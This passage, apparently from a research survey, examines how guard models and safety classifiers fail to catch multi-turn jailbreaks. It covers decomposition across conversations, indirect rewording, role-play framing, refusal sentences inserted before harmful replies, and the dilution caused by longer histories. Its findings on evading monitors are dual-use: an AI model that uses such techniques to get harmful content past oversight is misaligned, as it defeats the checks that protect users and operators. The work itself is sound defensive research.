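The operator could catch the five-turn conversation without showing the classifier earlier turns by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.34. Suppose 1% of harmless turns score above the new threshold. If the errors are independent, the classifier flags 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of harmless twenty-turn conversations at least once.

Real false alarms tend to cluster, since someone writing a crime novel may trigger several in one sitting, and this lowers the share of conversations affected. That share could in theory be as low as 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same conversations, and it can't exceed 20%, the sum of the twenty separate rates. To keep the share at 1% if errors were independent, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per turn, which means raising the threshold again.

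The problem is worse because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate per conversation. Out of a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or about 0.9%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

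The same arithmetic changes how to read published results. Corll reports that 81.5% of flagged conversations were attacks and takes this to mean that the phrase list is specific enough for production use. But attacks made up 5.5% of that test set. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, the same recall and false-positive rate would bring the figure down to about 0.75%. Other test sets also have a high share of attacks. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), about 1,000 of roughly 1,100 sessions contain no attack, and the paper points out that a classifier confined to one session applies its false-positive rate to all of these attack-free sessions.

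Whether a precision of 0.9% is tolerable depends on what a flag does. If every flag blocks the user, the service turns away about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one it stops. A flag could instead trigger a slower and better check. If that check confirms 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, about 72 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, and the precision rises to 42%. This assumes that the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is optimistic if both learned from similar data. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, use a similar two-stage check across many accounts. They give everything a score that takes little compute, then use a language model to check a few suspicious groups. Their monitor's advantage over an ordinary one persisted but narrowed as they added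 more harmless traffic.

### Why checking the replies isn't enough

An operator could ignore the build-up and rely on the output classifier to catch the harmful reply. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, expect this to work against many multi-turn jailbreaks, since gradual escalation is usually meant to elicit a reply that is forbidden in itself. They are probably right about those cases, because all the evidence is in that one reply. If the classifier misses it, the length of the conversation may have little to do with the failure.

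In other conversations, a user may collect harmful help across several replies, each too incomplete to violate the policy on its own. An output classifier that reads only the newest reply has no access to the earlier ones, so it can't detect that the combined help is a violation.

A reply can also be unclear without its question. If a chatbot answers, "The second option works better, and you should double the quantity," the conversation could be about bread or about something harmful. An exchange classifier can handle this if its input goes back to the turn that introduced the options.

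Replies that are appropriate for most askers are harder to classify. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls a request "dual-use" if it seems legitimate but could be harmful depending on the operational detail. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests chatbots on sets of prompts that pose the same underlying task, at the same level of detail, with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious purpose. A chatbot should help fully with the benign version and only within limits with the other two. An output classifier given only the reply therefore can't determine whether the chatbot helped too much, because whether a reply is appropriate depends on the asker's purpose.

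Reading the request doesn't always make the user's intent clear. OpenAI's researchers concede that intent is "relatively subjective", and their own intent classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. An operator can avoid judging intent by setting the same limit on detail for everyone. Whether a reply breaks the rule then depends only on the reply, but people with good reasons for asking also get less detail.

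### Identical transcripts

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same messages and receive the same replies, but one has an ordinary use for the answers and the other will misuse them. In Hu and Wang's terms, the distance between the two cases is zero, so no classifier whose only input is the transcript can distinguish them, even if it reads every turn.

A classifier can at best estimate how often people who produce a given transcript are malicious. If the answer is one in 200, flagging the transcript wrongs 199 people for each malicious user it stops, and passing it lets that user through. Which error is worse depends on how much damage the malicious user could do, and better training won't settle that. But an operator can look for evidence outside the transcript, such as a verified profession or the account's history.

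This limit applies only where the transcripts match. Many multi-turn jailbreaks probably contain signs that ordinary conversations lack, such as a change of subject whose only purpose is to reach the next request. How often this happens has to be measured.

### Permitted answers from separate conversations

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that permitted answers can add up to a forbidden one. Any complex text consists of parts and a structure that combines them. If each part is permissible, a user who knows the structure can ask for the parts separately and assemble the forbidden text afterwards. A filter that checks one text at a time passes every part, which is correct under a policy that covers single texts.

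The argument assumes that the user already knows the structure and which requests will produce the parts. Without this assumption, it would imply that every chatbot gives users access to any harmful text, since all text consists of letters and no chatbot can refuse to write letters. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that letters are no use to someone who doesn't already have the text. The threat is therefore serious only when the parts are hard to produce but easy to assemble, which they accept has to be assessed case by case.

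The other assumption is that the user requests the parts in separate conversations, so the filter never processes them together. If the user makes all the requests in one conversation, the argument still applies to a classifier that scores each turn separately, but not to one that reads the whole transcript and recognizes how the parts fit together.

In the 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues replace the question of whether a text is forbidden with a measure of how much the user has learned:

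leakage = p(a\*|h, q) × log [p(a\*|h, q) ÷ p(a\*|q)]

Here q is a question the user shouldn't be able to answer, a\* is the correct answer, and h is everything the user has gathered from the chatbot. The measure compares the user's confidence in the correct answer before and after the exchanges, and gives more weight to cases where the user ends up nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98, and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 scores only 0.02, though both are ninefold.

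They then prove that if a safeguard limits the expected leakage of any one exchange to ε, the leakage of k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the replies. This bound allows the total leakage to grow with the number of exchanges, but doesn't prove that it will. For example, a user who keeps receiving the same fact learns nothing new after the first time.

Guaranteeing a limit on leakage across a whole series of exchanges makes a chatbot less useful. One safeguard in the paper returns the chatbot's real answer with some probability and an empty one otherwise. Suppose the operator wants to keep total leakage over ten exchanges to at most 0.5, and the dependence term is zero. Each exchange may then leak up to 0.05. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.2, the chatbot can give its real answer only a quarter of the time, and honest users lose three quarters of the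 benefit. The operator would also need to know the worst possible leakage in advance, which nobody can calculate for a real chatbot. The result is best read as showing that strict guarantees reduce usefulness, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

In a small test in the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 check both questions and replies. They used only questions that the guard model flags when they are asked outright. When they gathered the answers indirectly, typically over six exchanges, it raised on average between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attempt. When they used an automated jailbreak method to press repeatedly for the answer itself, it raised between 0.13 and 2.07.

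Brown and colleagues call monitors that score one conversation at a time "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only across accounts. Storing more history doesn't always help. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same service records can be consistent both with one person combining the answers and with unrelated people each using their own. When that happens, no rule based on those records can tell the two cases apart without further evidence, such as a reliable link between accounts.

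### Theorems about perfect filters

Some impossibility results go further and apply to any filter. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of computation, to chatbots that write programs. No filter can decide for every program whether its behavior is permissible, because no algorithm can. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more general version in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a chatbot can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all others exists only if some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the policy forbids it.

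Amer and colleagues note that real chatbots have a maximum reply length, so the possible replies form a finite set and a perfect filter exists in principle, though no general method constructs it from the length limit. They also note that the theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error, so a filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts that almost nobody writes and still perform well in daily use. Their analysis does not cover combinations of several permitted outputs, so the theorem does not directly apply to multi-turn jailbreaks.

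In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography instead. They construct a language model that can solve a puzzle hidden in its prompt and follow the harmful instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They prove a similar result for output filters, including ones that see the prompt and have more computing power than the model.

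The assumption that the filter is weaker than the chatbot is realistic, since guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect. The rest of the argument is less realistic, and Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. A multi-turn jailbreak in ordinary language contains no puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. A person who reads the transcript from the beginning can often see where it is going.

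## Experiments on wording and fictional framing

Researchers test whether guard models respond to words or to meaning by changing one, keeping the other the same, and comparing the verdicts. They also reveal prompts piece by piece to see when the verdict changes. Almost all of these experiments use single messages or single replies. They are still relevant to multi-turn jailbreaks, because a guard model that depends on alarming words can miss a jailbreak spread over harmless-sounding messages even if its input contains all of them.

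### Question words and command words

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, began with the training data. They scored each word by its local mutual information with each label:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y|w) ÷ p(y)]

Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y|w) is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that label, and p(y) is the label's share overall. A word scores high if it is common and strongly associated with one label. In WildGuard's training data, the five highest-scoring entries for "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". "Write", "Generate" and "Create" were associated with "harmful". The paper calls the problem "keyword bias", though these are ordinary words that separate questions from commands, since the harmless training examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

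In the first experiment, Tasawong and colleagues made strings of 1 to 100 words drawn from the 100 words most associated with harm. The strings weren't sentences and asked for nothing. WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of these strings as they got longer, and flagged them more often than strings of random words. In the second experiment, the researchers appended up to 100 safe-associated words to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then wrongly passed as many as 135 of the prompts, and WildGuard as many as 20. Based on their recall on the same benchmark, NemoGuard would have missed about 40 and WildGuard about 5 without the added words, so the additions account for roughly 95 new misses by NemoGuard (14% of the prompts) and 15 by WildGuard (2%).

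Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, object that adding many such words may change what a prompt means, or give the classifier more real evidence for one label. The objection is strong against the first experiment, because a string of hostile-sounding words has no obviously correct label, and the comparison with random words controls for length and gibberish but not for hostility. It is weaker against the second, because adding question words to the end of a harmful request doesn't make the request harmless.

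The paper's tables are also evidence that WildGuard does more than count words. XSTest is a benchmark of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, with harmful prompts for contrast. In the harmful prompts, safe-associated words make up 36.2% of the text and harm-associated words 13.5%, compared with 9.6% and 34.4% in WildGuard's harmful training examples. WildGuard flagged 91.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, although a classifier that only counted words would pass most of them.

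Tasawong and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining. They scored a shuffled copy of each prompt, which keeps the vocabulary but loses most of the meaning, and subtracted a weighted part of that score from the original score. At full strength, subtracting the effect of harm-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. These words evidently carry some useful information, so an operator can't simply cancel their influence.

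### A refusal sentence in front of a harmful reply

Feng and colleagues changed much less text. They took harmful replies from two test sets, 282 from one and 394 from the other, and inserted one short sentence of refusal into each. A reply that declines and then gives the harmful help anyway is still harmful, so the verdict shouldn't change. As controls, they inserted other sentences, including a statement that Paris is the capital of France.

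They tested nine guard models with three refusal sentences and three controls. The table gives results for five of the models on the 282 replies, with the sentence at the start of each reply. A reply counts as newly missed if the model flagged the original but passed it with at least one of the three sentences.

| Guard model | Recall on original replies | Newly missed, refusal added | Newly missed, control added |
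|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard missed more than half of the replies it had previously caught. The effect also appeared when the refusal was in the middle or at the end, and in models whose makers haven't published their training data. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 newly missed 39.1% of the second set's replies when the refusal came last. Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones in the same family, by 6 to 7.5 percentage points on average.

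WildGuard seems to do more than match particular words: it detects that the text expresses a refusal and then wrongly classifies the whole reply as harmless. When Feng and colleagues tested pieces of the refusal sentences, a two-word refusal made WildGuard miss 4.6% of the replies and a full apology and refusal made it miss 37.7%, while a fragment without the refusal had no effect. In about 38% of the cases where the added sentence changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it didn't change the model's separate verdict on whether the reply was a refusal.

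An output classifier could miss a harmful reply when the chatbot hedges before helping. The inserted sentences are artificial, though, so these rates don't show how often the classifier would miss harmful replies containing a chatbot's own partial refusals.

### The same meaning in other words

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded whole replies. A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each reply and checked that they kept the original meaning. Six guard models scored the originals and paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if any paraphrase of a reply scored on the opposite side of the threshold from the original.

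Rewording a reply often removed an "unsafe" verdict but rarely created one. Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on 50% of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe (a score of 0.25 or below) and on 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe (0.75 or above). Across all six models, the rates ranged from 36% to 75% for replies confidently rated unsafe and from 0.06% to 0.80% for those confidently rated safe.

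I would put limited weight on the high figures.

 

Values such as 50.00% and 75.00% suggest that few replies fell in the confidently unsafe band, and a reply counted as flipped if the verdict changed for just one of its paraphrases. The same 4-billion-parameter model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may have lost the harmful content. Some of the original "unsafe" verdicts may also have been wrong, in which case a flip to "safe" would correct them. In one of the paper's examples, a guard model gave a plain apology a safety score of 0.98 but gave 0.41 to a refusal that contained the word "unsafe".

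Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a more tightly controlled test with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request appears in three versions: indirect, which only implies the aim; direct, which states it plainly; and blunt. Karne used two language models to check that the intent stayed the same, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts.

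| Guard model | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard 7B | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

The last column covers the 344 requests that the target model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those the target model refused and 4% of those it answered. Softer wording therefore got requests past the target model and the classifier together, which is a problem for any service that relies on one to catch what the other misses.

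To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, and therefore right to answer, Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original requests. Both graders rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, so most of the indirect requests still led to the harmful content originally sought. Loosening the guard models' threshold helped only partly. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, they let through more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

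Karne then looked for the cause inside Qwen3Guard. This involved computing the average difference in the model's internal activity between indirect and blunt requests, then adding that difference while the model processed an indirect request, without changing the text. Among the indirect requests that the target model had answered, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A difference computed only from indirect and blunt versions of harmless prompts raised it to 96%, and a random change of the same size left it at 26%. Bluntness itself seems to make this guard model more likely to label a request "unsafe". Karne treats the result as consistent with this explanation but not proof of it, because it comes from one guard model and one kind of intervention.

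Detectors that read a target model's internal signals have similar trouble. The three that Karne tested missed between 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing telltale words lowered the AUC of such detectors from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far worse than guessing, so the edited text probably still contained some cue that misled the detectors.

### How training data creates shortcuts

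Feng and colleagues counted the training examples that led to the refusal error. WildGuard's training data contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A model that learned "refusals are harmless" would make no mistakes on them. GuardReasoner's data contains 19,750 refusals, of which 114 are labeled harmful. The imbalance arises because developers find it convenient to collect harmless replies from chatbots trained to refuse and harmful ones from chatbots without that training.

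The two Nemotron models in the table above were trained on a different dataset, Aegis 2.0, or on data derived from it. Its creators had added 5,200 safe replies that offer alternatives, explain the harm or redirect the conversation. The refusal sentence barely affected either model. Both also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Annotators can also rely on shortcuts when they label data. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that annotators of one public data set marked harmless requests as unsafe because of their sensitive topics, and that annotators of another overlooked violations behind a professional persona. A guard model trained on such labels would learn the annotators' habits, and those habits would raise its score on a benchmark with the same kind of labels.

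Benchmark scores may also hide the problem. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, but its score fell from 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks to 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into training data. Reliance on familiar phrasing would produce a similar gap, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

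### Harmless examples with alarming words

The usual remedy is to train on harmless text that looks harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, applies this remedy on a large scale to an input classifier. The full data set, including the parts held back for evaluation and testing, has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful. For each narrow type of harmful request, the developers generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but have a legitimate purpose such as journalism, legal analysis or detection. The source data includes 155,769 of these counterparts. Since the same words appear under both labels, they no longer predict the label.

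Astroware likewise puts role-play and other disguises on both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the model can't infer the label from the disguise. It also keeps both prompts in each pair together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model could score well on a test prompt by having seen the other prompt's topic in training.

An early version lacked this balance. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather with near certainty.

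The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 over seven benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Comparing these averages with those of other systems doesn't isolate the effect of the twins, because the systems also differ in base model and data. The twins could also introduce a new shortcut. If harmless prompts usually state a scholarly or protective purpose, a classifier may learn to label any prompt that states one as harmless. Astroware also adds educational pretexts and claims of authority to harmful prompts, which should reduce this risk.

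Karne tested the remedy more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on different data mixtures and resetting the threshold each time. If a mixture had no harmless set of its own, Karne used ordinary user prompts as the harmless examples. OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Training mixture | Recall on indirect harmful requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, harmless prompts with alarming words |
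|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words at all three levels and a penalty for changing old scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

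The recall column covers 105 requests that the target model answered and that weren't in the training data. When all the indirect training examples were harmful, the guard model learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16.1% of harmless indirect prompts. Training on OR-Bench had the opposite effect. Its prompts are indirect, come close to harmful subjects and are all labeled safe, so recall on indirect harmful requests fell to 4%. Harmless examples with alarming words can therefore make a guard model worse if their style appears only under the "safe" label. The best training mixtures included both harmful and harmless examples of each style.

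Even the last mixture did worse than the previous one on harmful requests in persuasive wording, taken from an outside benchmark. Recall fell from 36% to 23%, still well above the original model's 8%.

### Two errors from one habit

A classifier that relies on particular words flags harmless text that contains them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and misses harmful text that doesn't. Training on more harmful requests, like lowering the threshold, can make the classifier catch more harmful text but also flag more harmless text. In the table's second row, recall rose from 24% to 42%, while false positives on harmless prompts with alarming words rose from 0.4% to 13.7%.

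Developers often test only whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a new guard model has a false-positive rate of 4% on XSTest, and presents this as evidence that the model handles such prompts well. This is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't show that the model catches harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, before any further training, flagged just 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts and still missed three quarters of the indirect harmful requests that the target model answered. A model can therefore learn the innocent uses of alarming words without learning to recognize harmful requests that don't contain them.

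Similarly, if only the harmful conversations in its training data are long, change subject and grow more complex, a conversation-level classifier may learn to flag any conversation with these features. The test data in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* therefore includes synthetic harmless conversations with the same features among its 8,182 safe conversations, alongside 5,856 jailbreak conversations.

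### Stories and role-play

A story can affect a classifier in two ways. It can surround a plainly worded request with other text, or it can turn the request into something a character says or does, which also changes the wording. There seems to be no published experiment that gives guard models the same harmful and harmless requests with and without a story and compares recall and false-positive rates. Such an experiment would also need a control for the extra text, since adding retrieved documents alone changed 3% to 24% of input classifiers' verdicts in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025).

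*GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a small classifier, notes that several of the harmful prompts the classifier missed were set inside elaborate stories or role-play personas. Others used indirect wording, and some snippets couldn't be judged without the surrounding turns. These examples show that such misses happen, but calculating how often the classifier misses fictional prompts would also require the number it caught.

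Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, collected 1,364 short multi-turn dialogues, mostly in Italian, from 48 master's students who tried to make a 7-billion-parameter chatbot break its rules. They labeled each dialogue with the techniques it used, grouped into seven families. The most common family, impersonation and fiction, appeared in 696 dialogues, and 105 of these succeeded (15.1%). Of the 110 dialogues with no particular technique, 7 succeeded (6.4%). Fiction may not account for the whole difference, because many dialogues combined several techniques and the students' tasks varied in difficulty.

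Giarrusso and colleagues tested detection with GPT-5, a general language model rather than a guard model. They gave it only the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreak dialogues and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 dialogues it had otherwise missed but lost 2, and it missed 18 both times.

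All 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so the test provides no false-positive rate. A long list of jailbreak techniques might help GPT-5 recognize them or just make it more suspicious of everyone. The results are broken down by the aim of the attack, not by technique, so they don't show whether fictional dialogues were harder to detect. In a second test, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each dialogue. At the level of the seven families, its average recall was 22% without the taxonomy and 26% with it. Giarrusso and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

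### Companion chatbots

*CompanionSafe* tests role-play over several turns, using 100 settings for each of 13 kinds of harm, or 1,300 in total. Each setting combines an invented user, a companion character suited to that user, and a situation. One language model plays the user and is told which harmful behavior to draw out, while the chatbot under test receives only its character description and the conversation. The researchers generated separate dialogues of 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns for every setting and ran all of them on ten chatbots. A third model judged whether any reply was harmful, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators.

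On average, 9.80% of completed one-turn dialogues contained a harmful reply. The share rose to 19.71% at three turns, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. A one-turn test would miss many of these failures, since the first reply was harmful in only 16.42% of the seven-turn dialogues that contained a harmful reply. The increase alone doesn't show that the build-up made each reply riskier, because longer dialogues also give a chatbot more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.80% chance of being harmful, about 51% of seven-turn dialogues would contain at least one harmful reply, far more than the observed share.

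The guard models then judged 857 examples from these role-plays, 528 of them unsafe and 329 safe. The recall and false-positive rates below follow from those counts and the accuracy and F1 figures in *CompanionSafe*.

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 35.4 | 23% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B with the study's policy | 26.4 | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56.1 | 47% | 33% |
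| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B with the study's policy | 58.5 | 46% | 19% |
| CompanionGuard | 77.5 | 74% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model | 78.6 | 94% | 73% |
| Flagging everything | 76.2 | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that F1 is a poor measure when most examples are unsafe. CompanionGuard, which the researchers trained on the same kind of dialogue, scores just over one point higher than a classifier that flags everything. It is more useful than that classifier because it catches about three quarters of the unsafe examples while passing nearly three quarters of the safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher F1 but flags most of the safe examples. Some of these false alarms may be reasonable early warnings, because the safe examples are the opening parts of conversations that later became unsafe.

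Llama Guard 3 missed more than three quarters of the unsafe examples, but role-play may not be the reason. Four of the 13 categories concern how a companion treats its user, such as manipulation or infidelity, and are far from the hazards Llama Guard was trained to detect. With the study's policy in its prompt, Llama Guard scored zero on all four. It also did poorly on privacy violations, a more familiar category, with an F1 of 15, so unfamiliar categories probably don't explain all the misses. The study can't measure the effect of role-play because it doesn't include versions of the same dialogues without it.

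### Recognizing harm and refusing it

The most controlled experiments on role-play tested target models. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both inside identical role-play frames that left the requests plainly visible. Refusal rates for the harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across models and request sets without role-play, and from 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over four frames.

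To see what had changed inside the models, they measured how far the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play:

ρ = ⟨δ, r⟩ ÷ (‖r‖² + ε)

Here r is the average difference in internal activity without role-play, δ is the same difference with it, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means the difference is about as strong in its original direction as it was without role-play, and a score near 0 means little of it remains. For requests that three models refused without role-play but not with it, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the point where the reply begins. For requests the models still refused with role-play, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30. The models' internal activity apparently still reflected the harm, but this had less influence on the reply.

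Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the models' internal activity at the start of the reply without changing the prompt. With selected settings, this restored refusal in up to 100% of the cases where role-play had removed it. That figure is exploratory because they built and tested the edits on the same requests, but related edits also changed refusal on separate requests. The activity they changed clearly affects refusal, but some of the edits also made the models refuse harmless requests, in one case raising the refusal rate by 87.4 percentage points.

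A guard model only has to recognize harm, not refuse to help with it, so role-play that leaves the request visible might fool it less often than it fools a chatbot. But many guard models generate their verdict after reading the whole prompt, and the harm signal could weaken at that point in the same way. Stories that reword the request are probably harder for both guard models and chatbots. When Karne softened the wording, the target model's internal measure of harm fell at the request itself, so a classifier relying on that measure had less to detect.

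## Experiments on how much of the conversation the classifier reads

A classifier that reads only the newest message can miss a jailbreak spread over many turns, but in several experiments, giving it more of the conversation made detection worse. Earlier turns supply context, but they can also dilute the harmful signal, and long inputs differ from the short examples most guard models were trained on. In the most direct test, Sheta and Masoudi had one detector score the same conversations with different amounts of history.

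### A detector that reads gradients

Their detector uses signals from inside the target model instead of a guard model. It follows a method that Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) developed for single prompts in *GradSafe*. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its error on a given output. Developers normally use gradients to train a model, but Xie and colleagues compute the gradient for a user's prompt paired with the reply "Sure" and leave the model unchanged. They found that in certain parts of the model, harmful prompts produce similar gradients and harmless prompts produce different ones. A plausible reason is that a model trained to refuse would need similar changes to accept any harmful request.

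They needed only two harmful and two harmless reference prompts to find those parts. They divided the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into about 2.5 million slices and kept the slices that best separated the harmful pair from the harmless pair. In slightly simplified form, the score of a new text x is

S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g)

L measures how poorly the model predicts "Sure" as the reply to x. ∇L is the gradient of L over the chosen slices, and g is the average gradient of the harmful reference prompts. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high cosine therefore means x affects the model much as the harmful reference prompts do. On a set of real user prompts, the method scored 0.755 out of a perfect 1, and the first Llama Guard scored 0.635.

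Sheta and Masoudi extended the method to conversations with a sliding window. With a window of three, the detector joins each user turn to the two before it, scores the result as one text, and takes the highest score as the conversation's score. A window of one is ordinary turn-level scoring. The widest window joins all the user turns and scores them once. The detector never reads the target model's replies, because it is meant to run before the model answers.

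### From one user turn to all of them

The attacks were the 537 human-written MHJ conversations and the 149 successful Crescendo ones. For comparison, Sheta and Masoudi took 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and matched their lengths to those of the MHJ attacks. The table gives the AUC for two target models.

| User turns scored together | Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo | Qwen2.5-7B, human-written attacks |
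|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama 3.1, more history made the detector worse at separating human-written attacks from ordinary chats. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the ordinary chats, it caught 51% of the attacks with one turn and 32% with the full history. Even among conversations with at least seven user turns, the AUC was higher with one turn (0.862) than with all of them (0.741). One turn also worked better than windows of three and seven turns for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to compare.

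Sheta and Masoudi attribute the decline to dilution, since every harmless turn adds a gradient that points away from the harmful reference. This fits the Llama results, but besides adding harmless text, a wider window also makes the input longer and less like the single prompts for which Xie and colleagues designed the method.

On Qwen2.5, the order reversed and the full history gave the highest AUC. This is weak evidence for more history, because the detector barely worked on this model. At the threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary chats, it caught 14.5% of attacks when it read one turn and 9.7% when it read the full history, while random guessing would have caught 10%. The window with the highest AUC therefore caught the fewest attacks at that threshold. An operator would have to choose the window separately for each target model, at the false-positive rate they can accept.

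Dilution also can't be the main reason the detector failed on Crescendo, because the AUC was still 0.50 with a window of one, where no other turn is present to dilute the signal. Sheta and Masoudi read the successful conversations and found neutral, formal questions that gradually narrowed, with the harmful content usually appearing in the chatbot's replies. Length may have exaggerated the failure. The Crescendo conversations averaged only about three user turns, while many ordinary chats were longer and so gave the detector more turns from which to take a high maximum score. But the full-history version takes no maximum, and it also ranked most of these attacks below ordinary chats.

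Three attempts to repair the detector all lowered its AUC. Subtracting the effect of the surrounding context reduced it from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72. Removing gradient directions common to harmless chats reduced it from 0.78 to 0.70 on a smaller sample. Sheta and Masoudi also replaced the single-prompt reference with one built for multi-turn input, which should have helped if unfamiliar input were the main problem. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.75, although a modest improvement could easily go undetected in a test on 20 attacks and 20 harmless chats.

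### A threshold that didn't transfer

The same detector had looked nearly perfect in an earlier test, where it had an AUC of 0.984 with a three-turn window. The harmless examples in that test were 183 chats written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly two turns long.

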